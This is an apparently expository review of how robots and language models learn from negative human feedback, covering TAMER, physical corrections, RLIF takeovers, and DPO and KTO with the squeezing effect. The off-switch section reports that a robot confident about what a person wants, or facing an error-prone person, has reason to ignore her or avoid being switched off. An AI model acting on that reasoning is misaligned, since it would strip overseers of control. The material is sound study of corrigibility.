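On most steps, the owner presses nothing. She may be satisfied, withholding praise, or in another room. TAMER skips its update when there is no signal, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. If the agent recorded a zero instead, its estimate for an action that earned praise would drift back towards zero once the praise stopped.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that silence means different things to different trainers. They asked university students and amateur dog trainers to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field, and sorted the trainers by how they usually responded:

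| Strategy | Right action | Wrong action | Number of trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

(The numbers add up to 227, but only 169 people took part in the two studies, so the numbers probably count training sessions.) For the largest group, silence meant "wrong". Very few trainers used it to mean "fine", although an owner who is busy with something else and speaks up only about mistakes uses it that way. People may behave differently when they sit down to train a dog.

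Loftin and colleagues' algorithm assumes that each trainer has one probability of staying silent after an action she judges right, another after one she judges wrong, and a small chance of misjudging the action. In one of their simulations, a reward-focused trainer stayed silent after 10% of the actions she judged right and 90% of those she judged wrong, and she misjudged 5%. Silence therefore followed 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the agent thought an action was 50% likely to be right, her silence should lower that estimate to 14%. Silence from a punishment-focused trainer with the opposite habits should raise it to 86%. Silence from a balanced trainer should leave it at 50%, because she is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions.

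The agent can work out which kind of trainer it has from a situation where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. It can look back at how the trainer responded to right and wrong actions there, and use that to interpret the trainer's silence in other situations.

In the first study, the basic version of the algorithm, which doesn't infer the trainer's strategy, learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions. The two methods that treated feedback as numbers did so in 17% and 19%. In the second study, which involved only dog trainers, the basic version had a success rate of 23%, compared with 50% for a version that did infer the strategy. This is the better test of whether interpreting silence helps, because the two versions were otherwise very similar. However, many people gave up before finishing, and only 26 of the 43 participants in the second study trained even one dog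 to the end.

In a simulated maze-like grid, the version that inferred the strategy needed about 15 explicit signals from a punishment-focused trainer, compared with 39 from a balanced trainer and 54 from a reward-focused one. As the agent improved, most of its actions were right, and the punishment-focused trainer could confirm them by saying nothing. However, she had to watch for 76 steps on average, compared with 44 for the balanced trainer. An agent that mistook a reward-focused trainer for a punishment-focused one, or the reverse, failed to learn the right behaviour in most runs, because it interpreted silence after its mistakes as approval, or silence after its successes as blame.

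### What the person expected

A punishment implies that the robot should have done something else, but it doesn't say what. Jeon and colleagues point to evidence that people reward and punish robots according to how well they do relative to expectations. In their version of the choice model, praise therefore stands for the trajectory the robot took, and punishment stands for the one the person expected. The probability of a punishment is

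exp(b × R(expected)) / (exp(b × R(expected)) + exp(b × R(taken))).

The robot can observe its own trajectory, but it has to guess what the owner expected. COACH avoids this guess by comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour, which the agent has access to.

The guess can completely change the lesson. Suppose again that the clear floor scores 0 and the long detour scores −2, while crossing the rug scores 0 if the rug is harmless and −5 if it is forbidden. The robot takes the detour, and the owner presses "bad". With b at 1, there are two cases:

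- If she expected it to take the clear floor, the probability of a punishment is 88% whether or not the rug is forbidden. The robot learns nothing about the rug.
- If a chair blocked the clear floor and she expected it to cross the rug, the probability is 88% if the rug is harmless and 5% if it is forbidden. The robot's belief that the rug is harmless should rise from 50% to 95%.

Now suppose the robot crosses the rug when she expected it to take the clear floor, and she presses "bad". The formula gives her a 99% chance of pressing "bad" if the rug is forbidden, but still a 50% chance if it is harmless, because the two routes would then be equally good. One punishment therefore raises the robot's belief that the rug is forbidden only from 50% to 67%. This seems too cautious. The option set contains only praise and punishment, so the formula assumes that an owner who doesn't mind either way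 will punish half the time, when a real owner would probably say nothing. If silence were a third option, the punishment would be stronger evidence.

Psychologists have found that people interpret feedback in light of what the teacher expected of them. According to Ho and colleagues' 2019 paper, learners took praise as good news and criticism as bad news when they thought the teacher did not know their ability, but the pattern reversed when they thought the teacher did. Praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expected little.

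Feedback can also be about future actions. Loftin and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people rewarded an agent in anticipation of a good action. An agent that always applies feedback to its last action would misinterpret these rewards.

### "Do not go into the water"

A bare "no" leaves the same questions unanswered as the button, and Knox and Stone treat the two as interchangeable. "Not on the rug" is more helpful because it names what the owner objects to, and she can say it before the robot moves. But it only rules behaviour out. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot can obey by not moving at all.

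They have the robot consider what else the person could have said. Someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Their model treats each possible sentence as an option and scores it by the average reward of all the trajectories consistent with it. This matches a standard linguistic model of how listeners infer more than a sentence's literal meaning, as with the friend who ate "some of the pizza".

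Suppose the robot is unsure whether the owner wants the cup on the table or wants it to stay put, and gives each a probability of one half. She can say "not on the rug" or "stay where you are". "Not on the rug" is consistent with taking the clear floor, taking the detour and standing still. The scores might be:

| | Clear floor | Detour | Standing still | Average for "not on the rug" | Score for "stay where you are" |
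|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the cup delivered | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| She wants the robot to stay put | −3 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With b at 1, she would choose "not on the rug" 88% of the time if she wanted the cup and 12% of the time if she wanted the robot to stay put. So hearing it makes the robot 88% sure that it should deliver the cup, even though she never mentioned the cup.

The inference holds only if she considered the alternative. If one wheel is already at the edge of the rug, she may shout the first words that come to mind, and the robot should then stop, at least for a moment. She might also grab the robot or switch it off, and those actions need their own interpretation.

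It is also hard to explain with this model why anyone would use a prohibition as a complete instruction. "Take the clear floor" would score 0 if she wanted the cup delivered, while "not on the rug" would score −2 because it allows so much useless behaviour. A prohibition makes more sense as an amendment to a task the robot already has. In their own grid example, Jeon and colleagues count only paths that reach the goal as consistent with "Avoid the rug". This rules out standing still, so the robot doesn't have to infer that it should move.

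To state a prohibition, the owner also has to know what went wrong. She may see that a trip went badly without being able to say why, and Knox and Stone point out that negative feedback is then much easier to give than advice.

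## What can an agent learn from being corrected or stopped?

After a punishment, the cup robot has to guess what its owner expected it to do instead. If she pushes it sideways off the rug, it has much less to guess, because the push also shows roughly where she would rather it went.

In the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, the option set for a correction contains every push the owner could have given, and each push stands for the trajectory it would produce. A push to the left is therefore evidence that she prefers the left side to both the robot's own path and the right side. Like a comparison between two paths to the table, the push gives no information about the goal.

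### Learning from a push

Most robots that work near people respond to a push but don't learn from it. Under *impedance control*, the usual method, the robot behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes and returns to the path when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an arm that carries a mug too high above a table. A person who wants the mug lower has to hold the arm down for the whole trip.

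They propose that the robot should treat the push as evidence that its reward weights are wrong. Their method works as follows:

1. The robot plans the best trajectory for its current weights and starts to follow it.
2. When the person pushes, the robot bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push. The start and end stay fixed, and the change spreads smoothly to the neighbouring points.
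3. The robot adds up each feature along the bent path and along the planned path. It changes its weights by α × (bent total − planned total), where α is a step size.
4. It plans again with the new weights and carries on with the same task.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from a version of the choice model in which pushing takes effort, so the person picks a path that scores well without being too far from the robot's own. The robot therefore treats the corrected path as an improvement, not as the ideal. It stores only its best estimate of the weights so that the calculation is fast enough to run during the push.

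Suppose the cup robot cares only about the length of the trip and plans to walk straight over the rug. The owner pushes it towards the edge. With α at 0.4, one update looks like this:

| | Length in steps | Steps on the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 10 | 4 |
| Bent path | 11 | 1 |
| Difference | +1 | −3 |
| Weight, before → after | −1 → −0.6 | 0 → −1.2 |

Under the old weights, the straight path scored −10 and a 12-step detour around the rug scored −12. Under the new weights, the straight path scores −10.8, the bent path −7.8 and the detour −7.2, so the robot takes the full detour even though the owner pushed it only part of the way. It will also avoid the next rug it meets, which it wouldn't do if it had just copied the bent path.

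Ten people tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: it tilted the cup, carried it too high, or passed over a laptop. Participants saw the desired path beforehand and had to get the arm to follow it while pushing it as little as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning method and twice with impedance control.

With the learning method, people pushed the arm with less force and for less time, and its path was closer to the desired one. They rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 under impedance control, but they did not find the robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

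There is good evidence that a robot should learn something from a push, but impedance control is an easy method to beat because it learns nothing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated a stronger competitor, a robot that kept the bent path as its new plan but did not update its weights. The simulated person had to correct this robot more often, and with more effort, to get it to stay clear of the laptop than one that did update them.

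The study with people also didn't test whether the robot could work out what a push was meant to correct, because the robot had only one weight to learn in each task.

### Which part of the push was deliberate?

In the worked example, the push also changed the weight on length from −1 to −0.6. The owner wanted to protect the rug and may have had no opinion about length. The robot will now walk up to two extra steps to avoid one step on the rug, and it will penalize wasted steps less everywhere else.

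People correcting a robot arm by hand easily change things by accident. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that assumes each push concerns a single feature. The robot puts all features on a common scale, finds the one that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. If that feature is the rug in the example, its weight still falls to −1.2, but the weight on length stays at −1. The robot still takes the detour, but it will now walk only 1.2 extra steps to avoid one step on the rug.

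In simulation, the two rules did equally well when the person's corrections were perfect. When the simulated person tended to accidentally pull the cup towards themselves, they had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight, and 3.56 if it updated one weight at a time.

A study with 12 people had more mixed results. When the arm carried the cup both too high and at the wrong angle, updating one weight at a time brought the learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, this rule preserved the cup's angle better but was worse at learning the right height. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and the rule attributed the whole push to tilt.

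In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they did not use significantly less time or force to correct it. They also knew which rule the robot was using, which could have influenced both their ratings and how they pushed.

Both rules treat successive pushes as independent evidence. If the owner pushes the robot off the rug and then pushes it back a little because it went too far, the robot learns from each push separately, although the two together show what she wanted. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead infers the weights from the whole ordered sequence.

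### When the robot has no feature for the rug

Choosing between features doesn't help if the right one is missing. Suppose the cup robot measures only the length of its path and its distance from the sofa, which stands beside the rug. When the owner pushes it off the rug, it moves closer to the sofa, so it infers that she wants it near the sofa. In the next room it will stay close to the sofa and roll over any rug in its way. If she corrects it again, it may draw another wrong conclusion from the same two features.

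A robot is less likely to learn the wrong preference if it learns less from a push that none of its candidate reward functions explains well. For example, someone who only wanted the robot near the sofa would have pushed it straight there, so a push in another direction is a reason to doubt that this was the goal. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, tested an inference method for this problem with people and a robot arm, and found that it reduced unintended learning. Learning less from poorly explained pushes could also help when somebody bumps into the robot by accident, since the update rule otherwise treats every force as deliberate.

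Caution doesn't teach the robot about rugs, though. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey) replaces the fixed list of features with a neural network that scores the robot's state directly. Training teaches the network to score the person's corrected path above nearby alternatives, which the program creates by deforming that path. The network can learn from demonstrations and rankings in the same way. The robot then searches for the highest-scoring path.

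In Mehta and Losey's experiments, this approach learned tasks more accurately than earlier methods, particularly when the robot's designers had not anticipated the task. But the network can learn about the rug only if the state it receives includes the rug's position. One push off a rug beside a sofa fits "avoid rugs" and "stay near sofas" equally well, so the owner may have to correct the robot in several rooms before it can tell which rule the owner means. Mehta and Losey still recommend giving the network any relevant features the designers know about.

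### What a stop conveys

Switching the robot off takes less effort than pushing it and is often safer, but it teaches the robot less. In the choice model, pressing the switch means the owner would rather the robot stay put than carry out its plan, so the robot should lower its estimate of the plan's reward. It learns nothing directly about whether the detour would have been better than the clear floor, or whether it should have set out at all.

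The robot can't tell from one stop which part of the plan was wrong, just as it can't from a recording labelled "failure". If the user stops several trips, the robot can look for what the abandoned plans had in common. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a navigation system by Kahn and colleagues that learns from many stops to predict the situations in which a user will halt the robot, and then avoids them.

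The robot can even learn the wrong lesson from a late stop. Suppose it is already in the middle of the rug when the owner presses the switch. In the model, a robot that is switched off stands on the rug for the rest of the time, which adds up to more steps on the rug than crossing it would have taken. If rug steps were the problem, she would have done better to let the robot finish crossing. The robot would therefore take her stop as evidence that she objects to something ahead, when in fact she reacted too slowly. A more realistic model would include the likelihood that she will pick the robot up off the rug.

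### The off-switch game

A robot has reason to let itself be stopped if it treats a stop as information about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple game. The robot has a plan but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to decide whether to press the off switch. Being off is worth zero.

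Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that crossing the rug is worth 5 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Crossing at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits and the owner allows the crossing only if she wants it, the average rises to 3, because the bad case is now worth 0. Waiting is better because her decision depends on something the robot doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

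The argument weakens when the person makes mistakes. If the owner made the wrong choice 45% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.75 in this example, so the robot would do better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. If the child pressed a big red button, that would reveal little about whether the trip should continue. A power cut that switches a robot off also gives it no information about anyone's preferences.

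*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different model. When the person is partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. A robot that has become too confident, perhaps by treating one owner's habits as many independent choices, would have less reason to let the person stop it.

### Taking over the controls

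With a vehicle or a remotely operated arm, a person can take control when something goes wrong, operate it for a while and hand control back. With DAgger, the machine doesn't always follow the expert's steering, and control can switch back and forth at random. People steer worse when the machine doesn't follow them, because they normally adjust each movement in response to the last one. With random switching, the steering seems to lag, and people may overcorrect.

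*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), where HG stands for "human-gated", lets the expert decide when to switch control between themselves and the policy. The expert watches the policy drive a car, takes over when the car gets into an unsafe position, steers it back to safety and returns control. The program records only the expert's actions during these takeovers, and otherwise trains in rounds as DAgger does.

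The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All policies started from the same 10,000 recorded expert actions and then trained for up to five more rounds. In simulation, the human-gated method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the expert controlled the car less of the time.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles for safety. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. The researchers caution that the test was too short to be statistically reliable.

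Like DAgger, HG-DAgger trains the policy without a negative signal, although the moment of takeover could provide one. It uses takeovers instead to set a danger threshold. The policy consists of several neural networks, and HG-DAgger measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. It records this uncertainty whenever the expert takes over and averages the last quarter of the recorded values to get the threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it.

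Kelly and colleagues say this method is unsuitable where the expert can't notice danger and react quickly. Late takeovers also produce less useful recordings. If the owner takes over only after the robot is on the rug, she teaches it to get off rugs but not to avoid them.

A robot can ask for help instead of relying on the expert to notice a problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot asks the expert to take over when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. The expert then doesn't have to watch all the time. But the robot won't ask if it is confident that it is allowed to cross the rug and expects to deliver the cup.

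Timing remains a problem in recent work on vision-language-action models. According to *TimelyDAgger* (2026), when the expert takes over is a key factor in how useful the expert's data is and how much the policy improves. Its method combines automatic monitoring with expert feedback to adjust when the robot hands over control.

### Treating the takeover as a punishment

Luo and colleagues use the negative signal that HG-DAgger discards. They point out that noticing a mistake is often easier for people than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision shows that something went wrong, but a car that copied her would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid that situation.

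RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and zero for every other step. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy that leads to as few interventions as possible, and needs no other reward to do so. The person can steer for a few steps after intervening, and the program adds those steps to the training data, but the robot doesn't have to imitate them.

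The −1 also affects earlier steps, because the algorithm takes future rewards into account. Suppose the owner always intervenes when the robot touches the rug, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot is sure to continue onto the rug, the step onto it is worth −1, the step before that −0.9, and a step five steps before the robot touches the rug −0.59. A step towards the clear floor is worth zero. The robot therefore learns to turn away early, even if the owner only gave it a clumsy shove at the rug's edge.

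In simulated walking and hand-control tasks, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger. The advantage was larger when the expert who took over was worse at the task, which fits the idea that RLIF learns from the decision to intervene, while DAgger copies what the expert does next. RLIF also did better on manipulation tasks with a real robot, where a person supervised training and intervened with a 3D mouse.

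The −1 was the only reward RLIF received, so this is strong evidence that negative feedback on the robot's own behaviour can be enough to improve it. But RLIF also learned from all of the robot's steps, while DAgger-style methods train only on the expert's actions, so the performance gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the −1 alone.

The interventions in simulation were also unusually well informed. In the main simulated strategy, a program estimated how much reward the robot's action and the expert's action would each eventually bring. When the robot's action was worse by more than a set margin, the program intervened with a fixed probability, typically 95%. The simulated expert could therefore judge actions well even if it performed the task badly. A tired or distracted person will miss mistakes, and a nervous one will intervene when nothing is wrong. Luo and colleagues found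 that several reasonable ways of deciding when to intervene worked well, but the method depends on people intervening more often when the robot is doing badly.

If the owner grabs the cup robot only when it touches the rug, it can earn zero, the highest total possible under RLIF, by standing at the front door all day. To get her cup delivered, she also has to intervene when the robot does too little, such as when it stands still.

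## How does a language model learn from an answer marked as bad?

Like the owner's "bad" button, a thumbs-down on a language model's answer marks the answer as unwanted without showing a better one. Developers can use it to make that answer less likely. But the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so lowering one raises others, which aren't necessarily good. Training can even lower the probability of the answer people preferred.

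### Good answers as demonstrations

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer y to a question x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on good answers that developers have collected. It is behavioural cloning with the question as the situation and the answer as the action, so its loss is −log π(y|x).

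It also has the same gap. Suppose a user asks how to dry a wet rug, and the model has three possible answers: A, "blot it with a towel" (probability 0.6); B, "use a wet vacuum" (0.3); and C, "scrub it hard" (0.1). A and B are fine, but C would ruin the rug. The model computes a score for each answer, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as the choice model. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes training can adjust each logit separately.

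If the good answer in the training data is A, one step of size 1 on the logits raises A's probability to 0.74. It lowers B's from 0.30 to 0.18 and C's from 0.10 to 0.07. The harmless vacuum (B) loses more probability than the harmful scrubbing (C) because the step lowers the logit of each answer other than A by that answer's probability.

### Using a rejected answer

The simplest way to use a bad answer is to reverse supervised fine-tuning and minimise log π(y|x), the log-probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, note that this loss has no lower limit and doesn't specify what the model should learn instead. Halving the answer's probability reduces the loss by 0.69 whether it starts at one in ten or one in a million, so training can keep reducing the loss by making an already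 unlikely answer even less likely.

An older method, unlikelihood training, avoids this. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in 2019, mainly to stop language models from repeating themselves. Its loss for an unwanted token is −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.1 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so once the token is unlikely, lowering its probability further barely reduces the loss.

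Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same question. It also needs a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, give the loss as −log σ(βΔ), where

Δ = log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

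and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since the reference model, and Δ is the preferred answer's gain over the rejected one.

The formula comes from the two-option choice model. Suppose a developer wants a model that gets high reward, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best such model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Solving for an answer's reward gives β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when people compare two answers to the same question, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

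The gradient of the loss has two halves. A training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

βσ(−βΔ) × [gradient of log π(y⁺|x) − gradient of log π(y⁻|x)].

The positive half is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, and the negative half is the same training in reverse on the rejected answer. The factor in front weakens both halves as the gap between the two answers grows, but slowly. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the preferred answer has to become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one before the factor falls to roughly half its starting value.

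The loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. It falls by the same amount whether the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, or the preferred answer becomes five times as likely and the rejected one stays the same.

Users seldom compare two answers, but they often rate one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, write its loss as

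- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) for a good answer
- λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a bad answer,

where r is log(π/π_ref) for that answer. The reference point z₀ reflects how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate for having, say, ten times as many thumbs-downs as thumbs-ups. The push on a bad answer is strongest when r is near z₀ and fades as r moves away in either direction.

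Afanasyev and Iov report that KTO has matched or beaten DPO in earlier work. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) found that DPO did slightly better. On 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, their starting model averaged 39.86, compared with 40.29 after training with KTO and 41.02 with DPO. They were not promoting either method, but their data came in pairs, so KTO could not benefit from being able to learn from unpaired answers.

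### What happens to the other answers

Suppose users mark C, the scrubbing answer, as bad, and the developer trains directly against it. Each step has size 1 on the logits:

| | A: blot | B: vacuum | C: scrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one step against C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| After three steps against C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| After one step against A instead | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

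B loses probability even though nobody marked it as bad. The first step lowers C's logit by 0.9 and raises each of the other logits by that answer's probability, so A's rises by 0.6 and B's by only 0.3. If A and B had shared C's lost probability in proportion to their own probabilities, B would have risen to about 0.32.

Continuing to penalize C makes this worse. The third step lowers the probability of C by less than 0.005, because it is already near zero, but lowers the probability of B by 0.08. By contrast, a step against A, the most likely answer, spreads probability more evenly.

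When training lowers the probability of an unlikely answer, probability shifts towards whatever the model already favours. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect* in 2025. Mouiche and Bahi repeated Ren and Sutherland's simplest experiment, which used a basic classification model instead of a language model, and found the same pattern. This independently confirms that the effect comes from the probability formula and doesn't require a large neural network.

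*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that DPO is prone to the squeezing effect late in training because the effect grows stronger as DPO keeps making the rejected answer less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes a similar problem in models that process both images and text. It attributes the instability to oversized gradients from "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already gives a low probability.

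### How the preferred answer can lose

Unlike the squeezing example, DPO always includes a preferred answer. If B is preferred and C is rejected, a step of size 1 toward B and an equal step away from C together raise B's logit by 1, lower C's by 1 and leave A's unchanged. The probabilities become 0.41 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.03 for C, so the preferred answer becomes more likely, as intended.

Real language models differ from this example in two ways. Their answers are sequences of tokens, so once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, only the negative half acts on the rest of the rejected one. They also use the same parameters for every answer, so a change to one answer affects similar ones.

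Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared training on one pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with training on many pairs. After one step on a single pair, the preferred answer and another similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. After one step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers, which let the update for one pair interfere with another.

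Training with DPO can make even the preferred answers much less likely. Mouiche and Bahi used it to train Pythia-410M, a small language model, on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. The log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the outputs that were already most likely rose by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, although in a 100-token answer each token becomes only about 11% less likely on average. On the same data, the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on another dataset it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B.

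DPO can improve what a model writes while making the preferred answers in its training data less likely. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that a few tokens accounted for much of this fall in probability, and they argue that this is why the model can still improve. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-hit token in an answer typically fell by about 10. A fall that large makes the whole answer thousands of times less likely, even if the model gives the other tokens much the same probability as before.

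### When training to refuse backfires

The outcome is worse if the lost probability goes to an answer with the opposite meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the probability of preferred answers *likelihood displacement* and shows that it can be catastrophic. In its experiments, training a model to refuse unsafe requests moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers, so the model became less likely to refuse.

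Razin and colleagues trace these failures to pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers are too similar. Suppose a developer marks "I can't help with that" as better than "I won't help with that". The model represents the two refusals in much the same way, so lowering the probability of the second can also lower the probability of the first. The lost probability then moves to other answers, possibly including one that helps with the request. The developer wanted a politer refusal, but the pair doesn't teach the model that helping would be worse than either refusal.

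They developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures this similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the two answers. In their experiments, removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. The robot arm of Miyamoto and colleagues learned more from failures that resembled successes, but that method did not train the arm to make the failures less likely. When training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer, using one that closely resembles a good answer can be harmful.

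### Does the negative half help at all?

These problems might be a reason to drop the rejected answers. Wang and colleagues tested what the negative half of the DPO gradient contributes over a whole training run, which analysing a single step can't show. They recorded the answers a fully trained model gave to new questions, then checked at earlier points in its training whether each half of the gradient was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

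On questions like those in the training data, the positive half accounted for most of the change in the model. On questions from a related dataset, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative half moved it away from them. Later in training, these effects reversed. The squeezing effect may therefore describe each step correctly without explaining the result of the whole run.

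Removing the negative half early in training made a judge prefer the model's answers less often, even though that half had been pulling away from the final answers. Removing the positive half late in training had the same effect. This is good evidence that rejected answers contribute something useful and that the penalty should be controlled rather than eliminated.

Wang and colleagues then gradually shifted the weight from the positive half to the negative half during training. This method beat standard DPO in their own comparison, which averaged three runs for each model.

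### Weakening the penalty

Mouiche and Bahi reduce the penalty for answers that are already improbable. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's logarithm in the DPO formula by

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If s is 0.2, g is 0.99 and the penalty barely changes. If s is 0.05, g is 0.08. The gate also makes the gap in the formula grow more slowly, so the positive half stays strong for longer.

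They compared the gate with other remedies on Pythia-410M. One was Ren and Sutherland's proposal to extend the supervised stage before DPO so that it includes the rejected answers. Another was Cal-DPO, which adds a fixed target for the implied reward. The figures are changes in log-probability:

| Method | Preferred answers | Gap between preferred and rejected | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
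| DPO | −11.90 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| Extended supervised stage, then DPO | −12.20 | 8.86 | −20.27 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | 8.48 | −1.42 |

In this test, Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not stop the preferred answers from becoming less likely. The test was independent of Ren and Sutherland, but the developers of a rival method ran it. Cal-DPO protected the preferred answers nearly as well as the gate did, so a gate isn't strictly necessary.

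Gate-DPO raised the probability of preferred answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. There is less evidence that it also improves the models' writing. Two AI judges compared answers to only 30 questions and preferred the gated versions 52.0% to 68.7% of the time, depending on the setup. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge that they still need to evaluate the method with human judgements and standard benchmarks.

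Wang and colleagues improved DPO by giving the negative half more weight late in training, when rejected answers are usually less likely. This could still be compatible with the results for the gate, because the gate reduces the penalty only on answers that have become improbable and leaves it almost unchanged on the others.

### Anchoring the preferred answer

Another remedy is to add a term to the training loss that directly favors keeping the preferred answer likely. The simplest version, DPO+SFT, adds the supervised fine-tuning loss for that answer. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty if the answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

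Im and colleagues compared both with standard DPO and with their own method, N-DPO, which tries to keep the combined probability of the two answers constant (after adjusting for length). The scores below are the percentage of answers that an AI judge preferred to GPT-4's, also adjusted for length:

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO+SFT | DPOP | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 25.5 |
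| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 9.9 |

Both anchored methods did worse than standard DPO on all three models. DPOP did preserve general ability. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly for every model, while standard DPO's fell. Im and colleagues had no stake in either anchoring method, but they were promoting N-DPO. They slightly overstate its advantage over DPO on Llama, reporting a gain of more than 20% in their abstract when their scores show about 15%.

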